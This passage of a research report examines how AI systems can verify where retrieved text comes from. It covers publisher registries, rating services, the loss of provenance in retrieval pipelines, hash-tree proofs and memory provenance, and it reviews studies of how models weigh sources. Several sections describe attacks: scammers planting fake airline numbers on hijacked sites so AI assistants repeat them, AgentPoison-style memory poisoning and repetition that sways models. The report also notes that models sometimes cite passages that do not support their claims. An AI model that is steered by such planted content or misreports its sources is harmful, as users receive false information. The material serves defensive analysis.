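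A .gov address shows that a government body runs the site, but that body could be a town council with no authority over medicines. The absence of a .gov address is even weaker evidence of who runs a site, since Germany's medicines regulator uses bfarm.de and the general public can also register .de addresses.

In scholarly publishing, a digital object identifier (DOI) is a permanent name for an article or dataset, but readers easily mistake it for a mark of quality. A publisher joins a registration agency such as Crossref, receives a prefix and registers its own articles under it. The agency reviews the publisher's membership application but not its articles. It can expel a publisher for fraud, but DOIs are meant to last indefinitely, and even a retracted paper keeps its DOI. The publisher can add a retraction notice to the record, so a system should read the record and not just confirm that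 the DOI exists. The prefix does not reliably identify the current publisher, because articles keep their old DOIs when a journal moves to another publisher.

ORCID gives researchers a 16-character identifier that distinguishes them from others with the same name. Anyone can register without proving who they are. But universities and publishers can add jobs and articles to a record with the researcher's permission, and ORCID shows who added each entry. A post at a hospital is therefore much more credible if the hospital added it than if the researcher did.

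The last character of an ORCID identifier catches typing errors. The calculation starts from zero, adds each of the first 15 digits to a running total and doubles the result each time. For 0000-0002-1825-0097, the totals after the leading zeros are 4, 10, 36, 76, 162, 324, 648 and 1,314. Dividing 1,314 by 11 leaves a remainder of 5, and 12 − 5 = 7, which matches the final digit. The check only tests whether the digits are consistent, so this identifier passes even though it belongs to Josiah Carberry, a fictional professor whom ORCID uses as an example.

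### Putting publishers and people into Content Credentials

The standard certificates for Content Credentials identify products. C2PA's *FAQs* explain that the core standard leaves out people and organisations to protect privacy. News publishers wanted their own names on their signatures, so the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, launched a list of verified publishers in September 2024. The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada were among the first to join, according to IPTC (2024). IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* also names the German broadcaster WDR and the news agency Agence France-Presse.

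A publisher needs approval from two organisations. The IPTC confirms the publisher's identity and issues a credential that lasts one year. One of five accepted certification authorities issues the signing certificate after confirming that the publisher is registered and that the applicant may act for it. These steps can happen in either order. Members of the IPTC or the European Broadcasting Union can apply to the IPTC from an email address already known to belong to a member. Other publishers must prove to the IPTC that the applicant belongs to the publisher's governing body or has its authorisation.

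The IPTC's certificate policy, updated in November 2026, does not allow two organisations on the list to use the same common name in their certificates, so a second "BBC" could not join under that name. It also does not allow a publisher to use a certificate that a software supplier shares among several customers, because every customer would then appear to be a verified publisher.

If a publisher's details turn out to be wrong, or somebody else is using its keys, the IPTC usually tries to allow 30 days for a remedy before it revokes the credential and asks the certification authority to revoke the certificate. In safety-critical cases it can act at once. Expired certificates stay on the list so that people can still check older content, and revoked ones may stay too. An AI system therefore has to check both that the publisher's certificate is on the list and that it hasn't been revoked.

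To identify people and other organisations, C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* points to identity assertions, which the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) designed. These are signed statements in a file's manifest about who had a role in making the file. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions* explains that a large organisation can sign with its own certificate. An individual can use an identity claims aggregator, a company that collects evidence such as a verified website, a social media account or an official identity document. According to the Initiative, the aggregator then issues a credential tied to one file.

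The reader has to decide which aggregators to trust. Anyone can create one type of issuer identifier and use it to sign any name. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* describes software that therefore rejects every such issuer unless the operator has put it on an approved list. Removing an issuer from the list withdraws the operator's trust in all its credentials. How long the underlying evidence stays accurate depends on its type. A social media account can change hands at any time, whereas a passport has an expiry date.

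### The Eli Lilly impostor

A platform can also change what its verification means. For years, a blue tick on Twitter meant that the company's staff had confirmed who ran a prominent account. On 9 November 2022, Twitter began giving the same tick to anyone who paid $8 a month, without checking their identity.

The next day somebody opened an account under the name of Eli Lilly, the American drugmaker, paid for a tick and posted, "We are excited to announce insulin is free now." The handle, @EliLillyandCo, looked more official than the company's real one, @LillyPad. The post stayed up for hours, and Eli Lilly had to apologise for it. Twitter suspended sales of the new subscription on 11 November. Eli Lilly's share price fell by more than 4 percent that day, which many people blamed on the impostor. Other drugmakers' shares fell too, so it is unclear how much of the drop the post caused.

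Twitter had issued the impostor's tick under its new rules, so the impostor did not have to forge it, but readers were still relying on the old rules. Clicking on the tick showed whether the account had received it for being notable or for paying, but the two kinds looked identical in the feed. As with the address and registration number in Carroll's certificate, readers could find the detail that mattered but did not see it by default.

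When Twitter brought the subscription back in December 2022, it reviewed accounts before giving them the blue tick, and gave businesses a gold one. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million, partly because users could pay for "verified" status without a meaningful identity check.

The word "verified" on a profile is useful to an AI system only if the system knows the platform's rules on the date of the check. A Twitter tick recorded in October 2022 is evidence of identity, but one recorded on 10 November may show only that someone paid for it. Better-run registries also change their rules, so the same caution applies to them.

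### Identity checks and quality ratings

Germain's hot-dog article would still have been false after a perfect identity check. Some organisations therefore rate how publishers work, which is separate from establishing who they are.

The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders set up the Journalism Trust Initiative, which assesses publishers' procedures. A publisher answers a standard set of questions about its ownership, funding, editorial rules and handling of errors, and publishes the answers. An outside auditor can then certify them. The initiative describes this as self-regulation against verifiable standards. The certificate does not cover individual articles, so a certified outlet can still publish a false story.

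NewsGuard's staff examine what a site publishes as well as how it operates. They award up to 100 points on nine criteria.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
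| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers | 5 |

Search and AI companies have an obvious use for such ratings. Microsoft has licensed NewsGuard's ratings, and its Bing chatbot used them in 2023. Bing has also adopted the Journalism Trust Initiative's data as a signal in search. The initiative offers platforms a direct data feed, which it promotes as a way to meet their duties under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

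American conservatives have accused NewsGuard of marking down outlets for their politics. In November 2024, shortly before becoming chairman of the FCC, Brendan Carr wrote to Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft about their dealings with NewsGuard, which he described as part of a "censorship cartel". NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and public, that it asks publishers for comment before criticising them, and that some conservative outlets score higher than liberal ones. It has cited Fox News, which scored higher than MSNBC.

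These replies weaken the charge without settling it. Raters could give a few conservative outlets high scores and still be biased against the rest. A lower average for conservative outlets could also be fair, if those outlets made more errors. A better test would compare the scores of outlets with similar records of error and correction but different political leanings. The risk of bias also varies between criteria. Anyone can check whether a site names its owner, but the two criteria worth the most points, 40 in total, require staff to choose which articles to examine and to decide what counts as misleading or responsible. An AI company that uses the ratings can rely less on those judgements by looking at the separate criteria and the written reasons as well as the total.

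The Journalism Trust Initiative is less open to this criticism because its auditors compare a publisher's practices with the answers it has published, though a publisher with good paperwork and poor reporting could still do well in an audit.

### Small publishers, anonymous sources and missing authorities

Every check places some burden on the publisher. Domain certificates are the least demanding, since Let's Encrypt issues them free. An EV certificate requires a registered organisation, a fee and someone to handle the paperwork. Applicants to the IPTC must give the name of a registered legal entity, which excludes bloggers without a company and exiled newsrooms that cannot safely register one.

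The IPTC's list also favours well-known organisations. Under its credential policy, the IPTC does not yet accept applications from everyone, and it prioritises applicants partly by how easily it can prove their identity. This is a sensible way to keep impostors out of a new registry, but it lets a large European broadcaster get in through an email from a known address, while a local radio station in Kenya has to assemble documents and wait.

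Where certification authorities are based also affects which publishers they can verify. None of the 30 authorities that voted on the CA/Browser Forum's schedule in 2025 is based in Africa or Latin America, nor is any of the five that the IPTC accepts. This hardly affects domain certificates, because software can test control of a domain from anywhere. But confirming a legal identity requires access to the local company register and someone who can interpret it. The IPTC asks its authorities to confirm that a publisher is registered in a "supported jurisdiction", which excludes publishers in countries that an authority does not cover.

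Anonymous sources cannot solve the problem by paying more. Some would be in danger if named, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that the law may even require an organisation to protect a person's identity. The Journalism Trust Initiative wants platforms to cut off traffic to "anonymous disinformation mills". But an automated system can detect a missing name far more easily than a lie, so it might also penalise honest anonymous sites.

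NewsGuard's points system treats anonymity less harshly. A site that hides its owners, editors and writers but meets every other criterion loses 7.5 + 5 + 5 = 17.5 points and scores 82.5, which NewsGuard classes as generally credible. However, a small site in a less widely spoken language may never be rated, because NewsGuard's staff may never notice it.

The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that an AI system cannot read every page on a subject, so its sources have to be selected somehow. Without a registry or rating, the search engine's ranking and the model's own tendencies determine which sources count, and publishers usually cannot see those criteria or appeal against the result. A registry with written rules at least gives a rejected publisher a basis for challenging the decision. Comodo's treatment of Carroll shows how much the rules matter. One employee made the decision without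 specific instructions, and senior managers reviewed it only after public complaints.

This is a good argument for having accountable checkers, but not for having only a few. If publishers had to be on one particular list to appear in AI answers, a mistake in that list could exclude a publisher from all of them at once. An AI company can limit the damage by accepting several registries, including national and regional ones, and by asking each to explain its decisions and provide an appeals procedure.

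Anonymous sources can also rely on an intermediary. A human rights group could privately confirm who filmed a video, then sign and publish it under its own name. Readers could verify the publisher but wouldn't learn who filmed the video, much as when a reporter quotes an unnamed official. The group would need to protect its records, since anyone who obtained them could identify the source.

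## What happens to provenance when content is retrieved and processed?

Checks on keys, connections and company registers help an AI system only if their results stay attached to the text until the model uses it. Retrieval software usually passes on the text without the evidence of where it came from.

Suppose the medicines regulator publishes an article about a drug on its website, and the head of the page links to a signed manifest. The article has eight passages. Passage 3 gives 40 mg as the maximum daily dose, and passage 4 lowers the limit to 10 mg for people with kidney disease. A company copies the article into the search index behind its AI assistant.

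### From the web page to the agent's notes

Every stage of processing removes some evidence of origin, although the company could keep most of it.

| Step | Evidence of origin lost | What the company could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling (downloading the page) | The secure connection, which ends with the download | The original file, its hash, the address, the time and the site's certificate |
| Removing the layout | The link to the manifest, and the boundaries between the article, comments and advertisements | The manifest, and an author label for each block of text |
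| Splitting into passages | The match with the signature, which covers the whole article | Each passage's position and a link to the stored original |
| Indexing | The other addresses where the same passage appeared | A list of those addresses |
| Ranking | The difference between the regulator's page and a copy, if ranking ignores it | The source's category, in a field of its own |
| Caching (storing results for reuse) | News of later corrections or withdrawals | The time of the download and a date for checking again |
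| Return through a tool | Anything the tool's output format has no field for | An identifier that leads back to the full record |
| Summary | The regulator's exact words | A link from each statement to its passage |
| Storage in memory | The difference between what the user said and what a website said | A source for each statement |

The best time to check the signature is right after the download, while the article is whole and the manifest is still online. The company can then store the result with every passage. If it waits until a user asks a question, the software may have only passage 3 in plain text, and no signature covers that passage alone.

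Companies that use someone else's web crawl may never receive the provenance evidence. Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, provides each page in two files, one with the full HTML and one with only the text. Pew Research Center collected both for a study of AI-written pages. Software that starts from the HTML can still find the link to the regulator's manifest, but the text file doesn't show that a manifest existed.

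Indexing can confuse copies with independent sources. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) prepared a question-answering dataset with 973,367 rows of evidence and found that 464,067 of them, nearly half, were duplicates. It merged the duplicates, leaving 509,300 passages, and kept links to the originals. Without such links, the regulator's passage might be stored only under the address of a pharmacy that had copied it. If the index instead keeps every copy as a separate entry, an agent that finds the dose on forty pharmacy sites may count a single statement as forty confirmations.

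Caching leaves the signature intact but can make it misleading. If the regulator lowers the dose on Monday and the cache lasts a week, the assistant may give the old figure until the following Monday, and the old article's signature will still pass verification.

The regulator's signature cannot cover the summary, because the model wrote it. The company can sign the summary in its own name and record which passage it came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of how to record what agents do, separates this kind of record from evidence that the passage supports the summary. A link can show that the model produced "maximum 40 mg" from passage 3, but somebody still has to check whether the passage supports that statement.

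### Why a page's address is weak evidence of authorship

By the time text reaches the model, the page's address is often the only remaining evidence of where it came from. The address shows which domain served the page but not who wrote the text, and the domain's owner may have lost control of that part of the site.

Large organisations have many subdomains, such as test.example.gov, and often point them at rented cloud servers. If staff cancel a server but forget to delete the DNS entry pointing to it, a stranger may be able to claim the same server name and publish under the organisation's domain. In February 2025, dozens of addresses under cdc.gov, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's domain, led to pages about pornographic videos. Portal and Burton, of the security company Infoblox, traced them all to one forgotten, hijacked subdomain. Later that year, 404 Media found AI-generated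 spam on subdomains of Nvidia, Stanford, NPR and vaccines.gov. The NPR subdomain appeared to be left over from a project begun in 2014. Nvidia's went offline less than two hours after a reporter asked about it.

Checking the connection would not have detected either case, because a hijacker who controls a domain name can get a valid certificate for it. A system that accepts everything ending in .gov would therefore class the spam on vaccines.gov as a verified government page.

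Outsiders can also put content on a site whose owner is still in control. In December 2025 Aurascape, a security company, described a campaign to make AI assistants give out fake phone numbers for airline reservations. The scammers planted the numbers on hacked government and university sites, on WordPress blogs, in YouTube descriptions and in Yelp reviews. According to Gizmodo, they copied the likely wording of users' questions and repeated the airline's name next to the number, which makes ranking software more likely to treat a passage as highly relevant. In Aurascape's tests, Perplexity gave out a scam number for Emirates, and Google's AI Overviews also returned fake numbers.

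ZeroFox, another security company, found similar numbers in files on the University of Michigan's domain. The scammers then reposted the numbers on unrelated sites such as Goodreads, so they seemed to come from several sources. ZeroFox believes that Gemini and Copilot score sources partly by domain and favour .gov and .edu addresses. The company is inferring this from outside, because the ranking systems are private, but it fits the scammers' choice of sites.

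Domains also change owners. TechRadar's *Criminals and scammers are using hacked websites and expired domain names* reports that ChatGPT drew some of its recommendations from sites on expired domains, including former charity domains that had become gambling sites. The new owner of an expired domain also inherits every old link and good review that points to it. A company can limit this risk by recording when it confirmed a domain's owner and checking again if the registration changes.

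An honest site can publish somebody else's words, either by running a syndicated article or by mirroring another site. A hundred newspapers may run the same agency report, and a university may host a complete copy of a regulator's site. The address then identifies a real publisher, but it would be wrong to credit that publisher with the text.

Many pages also have several authors. Below the regulator's article, a reader might comment, "I take 80 mg and feel fine." On the screen, a box and a username separate the comment from the article. Once software removes the layout, both are identified only as text from the regulator's domain, and the splitter may put them in the same passage. Labelling each block with its author would preserve the distinction, but the software has to add the labels before it discards the HTML.

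### Signing an article so that one passage can stand alone

A publisher can use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, to fix the problem that splitting causes. The regulator's software hashes each of the eight passages, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four values. Repeating this gives two values and then one, the root, which is the only value the regulator signs.

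In a toy version, the hashes of the passages are the eight numbers in the first row below. We combine a pair by multiplying the left number by 3, adding the right number, and taking the remainder after dividing the result by 97.

| Level of the tree | Values |
|---|---|
| Passages 1 to 8 | 12, 40, 7, 60, 33, 81, 5, 52 |
| Pairs | 76, 81, 83, 67 |
| Groups of four | 18, 25 |
| Root | 79 |

An AI system that retrieves only passage 3 also needs the signed root and three other hashes: 60 for passage 4, 76 for passages 1 and 2, and 25 for passages 5 to 8. It hashes passage 3, gets 7, and works upwards:

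- 3 × 7 + 60 = 81
- 3 × 76 + 81 = 309, which leaves 18
- 3 × 18 + 25 = 79

The result matches the root that the regulator signed. If somebody changes 40 mg to 400 mg and the passage's hash becomes 9, the same steps give 87, 24 and 0, so the check fails. In this toy version, a forger could make the altered passage pass by replacing the 60 with 54. Real hash functions make such substitutes infeasible to find.

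The proof stays small even for long documents. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI* gives the limit as log₂ n hashes, rounded up, for n entries.

The 2026 paper applies this formula to certificates in cloud systems. Eight passages need three hashes, a thousand need ten and a million need twenty. Three SHA-256 hashes take up 96 bytes.

*MerkleSpeech* (2026) applies the same idea to recorded speech, so a listener can check a single chunk of a recording. The hash for each chunk also covers the chunk's number and an identifier for the recording, which ties the chunk to its position in that recording. A publisher of text could do the same with passage numbers.

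Retrieval software may divide the article at different points than the regulator did. If a retrieved passage runs from the middle of the regulator's passage 3 to the middle of passage 4, the system has to store both of the regulator's passages in full to check either. Those two form a pair, so one proof with two hashes, 76 and 25, covers both.

The proof does not protect against omitted context. Passage 3 passes the check even if the system never retrieves passage 4, so the assistant could tell someone with kidney disease that 40 mg is safe and still have a valid proof for the sentence it relied on. *A forgery attack on the Block.co blockchain-based digital credential certification system* (2026) lists it as a privacy benefit that a checker needs no data from the rest of the tree, but for a medical article this property is a danger. The regulator can reduce the danger by keeping each warning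 in the same passage as the dose. The system can also fetch the neighbouring passages, since the proof shows where passage 3 belongs.

Old roots also stay valid after the regulator corrects an article. The regulator could add corrections to the end of a growing tree and sign each new root. Another kind of hash proof would then show that the new tree only adds to the old one, but the system would still have to request the latest root.

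### Finding the original of an unlabelled copy

A hash tree doesn't help with a copy that has lost its proof or with text that nobody signed, but the system can search for the original. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* recommends showing readers where else on the web the exact same words appear. Search engines can already do this without publishers' cooperation. The memo calls the result "fuzzy" because a match does not always reveal the origin. Two matching pages may both have copied a third, and a crawler may find a later copy before the original.

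Exact matching misses edited copies, so software can measure similarity instead. A simple measure divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Take the sentence "The maximum daily dose for adults is 40 mg" and compare it with two others.

| Possible copy | Shared words | Different words in total | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum daily dose for adults is 400 mg | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |
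| Adults should take no more than 40 mg a day | 3 | 16 | 0.19 |

The dangerous forgery scores far higher than the accurate paraphrase. Faizan and Alharthi use this measure to match document titles and accept scores of 0.34 or more. At that threshold, the software would link the forgery to the regulator and miss the paraphrase. Embeddings usually match paraphrases better, but they can place 40 mg and 400 mg close together.

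Comparing a copy with a larger collection produces more false matches. If the software wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a million, comparing a copy with ten million passages will produce about ten false matches. Standard warnings and legal notices are especially prone to this because many publishers use nearly the same wording.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a watermark in a picture may survive and make it possible to find a lost manifest. Watermarks in text are weaker. The Federation of American Scientists points out that paraphrasing removes them and that attackers can imitate them.

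A similarity score, like a watermark match, only identifies a possible source. The system should fetch that source from the regulator's own site and compare it with the copy word by word. If the two are identical, the system can cite the regulator's page directly. If only the dose differs, it has found either an error or a forgery.

### What current systems record

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed documentation from Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI, and found that none of the four provides cryptographic provenance for the collections its models search. Bedrock and OpenAI's search tools return a source address with each result. Anthropic and Google offer features that attach citations to the generated text, but these citations are the model's own attributions and would not reveal whether someone had altered the stored documents. The documentation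 dates from 22 May 2026, so the companies may have added features since.

Anthropic already signs the blocks of reasoning that Claude produces, so that its servers can confirm they are genuine when a developer's software sends them back. Google does the same for Gemini 3, and one version rejects a request if a required signature is missing. These signatures protect the model's own intermediate work but not the retrieved article it was reasoning about, although signing stored passages would require similar technology.

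Records of what agents do are no better protected. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that the descriptions of the tracing systems they tabulated do not report signatures, tamper-evidence or attestation. Some of these systems may have protections that their designers did not describe, but as described, their records are only as trustworthy as whoever holds them. An auditor investigating a wrong dose would usually have to rely on a log held by the company under investigation.

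Wang and colleagues also grade links in a record by how they arose. Software can log directly that passage 3 was in the model's prompt. A person or another model judges afterwards whether the passage supports the answer. A citation that the model writes is the weakest of the three because it is only a declaration, and models sometimes cite sources that do not support their claims. An audit record should distinguish these three kinds of link.

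Even better retrieval software would have few signatures to preserve. Nobody appears to have published a count of signed text on the web, so the nearest measure comes from news photographs. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) examined 7,350 images from 477 news publishers in November and found Content Credentials on about 40 of the images (0.54 percent). The share for text is probably lower, because the C2PA standard has covered plain text only since December 2025.

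Signatures identify news publishers even less often than that. In July, IPTC found manifests on 15 of 6,845 images and published the details in *C2PA content credentials* (2026). Thirteen passed validation, one had changed after signing and one had an expired certificate. Most of the certificates identified the maker of a tool: OpenAI had issued them for six images, Adobe for three and Canva for two. IPTC had issued the other four.

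The figures measure how much signed content reaches readers, which may be less than publishers sign. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most upload systems remove the credentials. Even if publishers sign more than this, an AI system that accepted only signed pages would have almost none to use.

### Provenance in an agent's memory

An agent's memory consists of notes that the agent writes in one session and reads in later ones, so a false statement from a web page can influence an answer weeks after the agent visited the page. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites AgentPoison, a 2024 attack on stored memories and documents, which got its planted entries retrieved 82 percent of the time and achieved the attacker's aim 62.6 percent of the time.

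Several designs attach a source to each memory. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores four fields: the agent that wrote the entry, the protocol it arrived through, the agent's trust score at the time and a history of changes. These fields let an operator find everything a compromised agent wrote. They are less useful for tracing a dose, because one agent could save the regulator's figure and a stranger's comment through the same protocol, and the source fields of the two entries would look alike. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a fuller entry, with a signature, a trail back to the user's request, a label for untrusted data and an expiry date.

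Signing memories also has limits. In *SMSR* (2026), a server tags each entry using a secret key, and the agent can retrieve only entries with valid tags. Someone without the key has at most a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing a valid tag. But the tag covers the text, the session and the time, not the source. If the agent reads a scammer's page and saves a note about it in the normal way, the server tags that note too. The tag stops outsiders from writing directly to the memory, and a separate part of the design has to deal with bad entries that arrive through the agent.

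The agent's own note-taking can also erase the source. *Ground Truth First* summarises work by Louck (2026), which proves that defences based on an entry's content or ancestry fail when its origin is laundered, which can happen when the agent summarises the entry, a trusted tool repeats it, or an attacker fakes agreement between sources. Louck's remedy permanently ties an entry's authority to its origin, so rewriting the entry cannot raise its authority. No attack succeeded against this defence in the tests.

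A permanent label creates a new problem when the agent merges notes. Suppose a user says, "I take 20 mg a day," a forum gives the maximum as 80 mg, and the agent combines the two into one note. If the note gets the user's level of trust, the agent will trust the forum's figure as much as the user's statement. If the note gets the forum's level, the agent will also distrust what the user said. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), which tested six models, observed the second problem in models that respected the labels. They asked users again for details the users had already given.

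The cautious rule labels a larger share of summaries untrusted as they draw on more entries. If 5 percent of entries are untrusted and a summary draws on 20 entries chosen at random, the chance that at least one is untrusted is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, so the rule would label most long summaries untrusted. Recording a source for each statement avoids this, provided the agent separates the statements correctly.

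*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, builds on a scheme that tags every memory with a class of source and quarantines memories that did not come from the user's intent. A record of each action can then point to the state of the memory behind it. An auditor could see, for example, that an agent made a payment because of a quarantined tool result. Rampalli warns that the pointer is only a claim until somebody follows it and checks the memory.

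Source labels are also useful after an attack. *memorywire* (2026) planted 30 harmful entries in a memory store and compared seven ways of cleaning it. The score combined how much harmful material each method removed, how much useful material it kept and how well it prevented the attack from returning. Doing nothing and deleting everything both scored zero. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. *Ask, Forget, Repair* similarly found that withdrawing a malicious source worked only if the agent's notes had preserved where each entry came from. Deleting old entries by date removed genuine facts along with planted ones.

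No automatic method in the *memorywire* tests could safely remove an instruction hidden inside an otherwise genuine entry from a trusted source. Deleting the entry would also delete the fact it contained, so the software sets such entries aside for a person to review.

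## Do AI models weigh sources well and report them correctly?

Even if retrieval software keeps a full record of where each passage came from, the model still has to use that record. If the medicines regulator gives a maximum dose of 40 mg and a forum gives 80 mg, the model should give the regulator more weight and credit the figure to the right page. Models tend to favour official and well-known sources, but repeating a claim can reverse that preference. They also often cite passages that they did not draw on or that do not support what they wrote.

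### Relevance before reliability

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected 238 contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and 2,208 paragraphs from web pages on both sides. They showed each of five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, one paragraph supporting each answer and recorded which answer it gave.

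They then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral did not help a paragraph win, and sometimes hurt its chances. Adding an opening line saying that the text was about the question helped a good deal, although such a line is not evidence that the text is reliable.

Wan and colleagues withheld web addresses and publication dates, so their experiment could not show whether models recognise reliable publishers. The five models they tested are also several generations old. Later researchers did show models the source.

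### Do models favour reliable sources?

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models on fictional people, buildings and events, so that the models could not already know the answers. They wrote 7,440 pairs of records that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They measured how likely a model was to choose each answer, first with no sources named and then with each record credited to an invented source. If naming the sources raises the probability of a government agency's answer from 50 to 60 percent, the preference for the agency is 10 points. Subtracting the probability measured without sources removes any bias towards the answer itself.

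Eleven of the 13 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

Preferences among real outlets can be sensible too. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compared one model's ranking of eight news brands with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades outlets, and found a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. With only eight brands, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00, so the true agreement could be much weaker. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models and found that a source's reputation with them depended on the subject. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal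 of Medicine* 96 percent of the time when the topic was medicine, but 19 percent when it was computer vision.

But a source's name can also outweigh the content. Khan and colleagues gave models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names between articles, the models' choices shifted noticeably towards the articles that now had the favoured names. Instructing the models not to favour any source did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference. The experiment shows that a false label can change which article a model chooses, but not that the models chose badly, because no article was the correct choice.

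Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, measured how much such preferences harm users. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers, and let the models search the web. They compared pairs of results in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other, counting only cases where the model chose exactly one of the two.

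| Where the two items came from | How often the model chose the worse item (median) |
|---|---|
| Worse item from a favoured site, better item from a disfavoured one | 68% |
| Both items from neutral sites | 19% |
| Worse item from a disfavoured site, better item from a favoured one | 2% |

Favoured sites might have better listings in ways the requirements did not capture. To rule this out, Song and colleagues kept the titles and descriptions fixed and swapped only the sites' names and addresses. The same item then did 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points better under a favoured site's name, depending on the model and the type of request. In a separate test that hid the sources and then restored them, most of the effect came from the web address alone, although an address is weak evidence of who wrote the text.

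A shopper might reasonably use a site's reputation to guess what a listing leaves out. Models did this with prices, assuming that a favoured retailer was cheap. When the researchers added the same price to both listings, the preference weakened in all five models tested. The share of choices going to the favoured retailer's product fell only from 96 percent to about 89 for Llama 4 Maverick, but from 88 percent to 59 for Tulu 3 8B, where 50 would mean no preference.

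Training can create such habits. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products in which one invented retailer had the better product 80 percent of the time. When two products were equally good, the models later chose that retailer's product 70 to 75 percent of the time. They had learned a reputation that was accurate on average, but they also applied it where it didn't help.

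None of these experiments gave the models evidence that a name was genuine. The models responded to the name itself, and not always consistently. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of comparisons under its usual name, but in only 53 percent under its X handle. An impostor using the familiar name could therefore be preferred more often than the real organisation using its handle.

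### Repetition can outweigh authority

Schuster and colleagues also gave models a government agency's claim and a conflicting claim from social media users that appeared more than once. They varied the number of copies and the number of users separately, then measured how much the models' preference changed from the original comparison.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference (points) |
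|---|---|
| Two copies, credited to two different users | 33.9 |
| Two copies, both credited to the same user | 30.0 |
| One copy, credited to two different users | 6.2 |

Repeating one user's statement adds no evidence, though the same statement from a second user might. Yet the extra copy affected the models strongly and the extra user only slightly. With two copies of the social media claim, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. So if a search returns a regulator's notice once and several copies of the same mistaken forum post, a model could favour the post over the notice.

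Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Combining a prompt with extra training worked better for one small model, Gemma 3 4B. It cut the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent and kept at least 72.5 percent of the original preference between sources. The tested models had to answer without reasoning step by step, so models that reason first may resist repetition better. Retrieval software can also merge identical copies before the model reads them, although copies often differ slightly.

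### Signs of credibility inside the text

An author can make a page look reliable by describing careful methods and giving precise figures. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models check such details. They wrote workplace message threads in which four sources estimated the same quantity, and attached either valid or impossible statistics to one of the estimates.

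In one case, a source reported a customer retention rate of 75 percent from a sample of 2,400, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 74.97 to 75.03. The usual formula for the margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 0.017,

or about 1.7 percentage points either way. The source had claimed 0.03 points, which is nearly 60 times too small.

When asked to review the claim by itself, each of the six models identified the impossible statistics at least 95 percent of the time. In the threads, however, adding impossible statistics gave the source about 74 percent of the extra influence that valid statistics gave it. In one thread, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that a source's interval was suspiciously narrow, but then settled on an estimate of 52 to 55 percent, close to that source's 49 percent and far from the roughly 82 percent the others claimed.

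The researchers also tried a checklist that named the exact statistical errors to look for. The scores below show how closely the model's estimate followed the source when that source disagreed with all the others, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

| Model | Impossible statistics, no checklist | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
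|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

When prompted, GPT-5.4 discounted the impossible statistics and barely changed its treatment of valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that prompting produces blanket scepticism is too pessimistic about that model. The two larger Claude models also became better at telling impossible statistics from valid ones, though they gave somewhat less weight to good evidence. The other three models did not improve in any useful way. Even for the models that improved, an operator will rarely know in advance which errors to list in the prompt.

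A source's description of its own methods also matters. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gave models two versions of an informant with the same twenty-week forecasting record. In one, the informant attributed the forecasts to a measuring post, and in the other to a river spirit. Every model trusted the river-spirit version less on natural causes. This is reasonable if the description is honest, because knowing a source's method helps to predict where its good record will continue. But a dishonest source can falsely claim to have used the measuring post.

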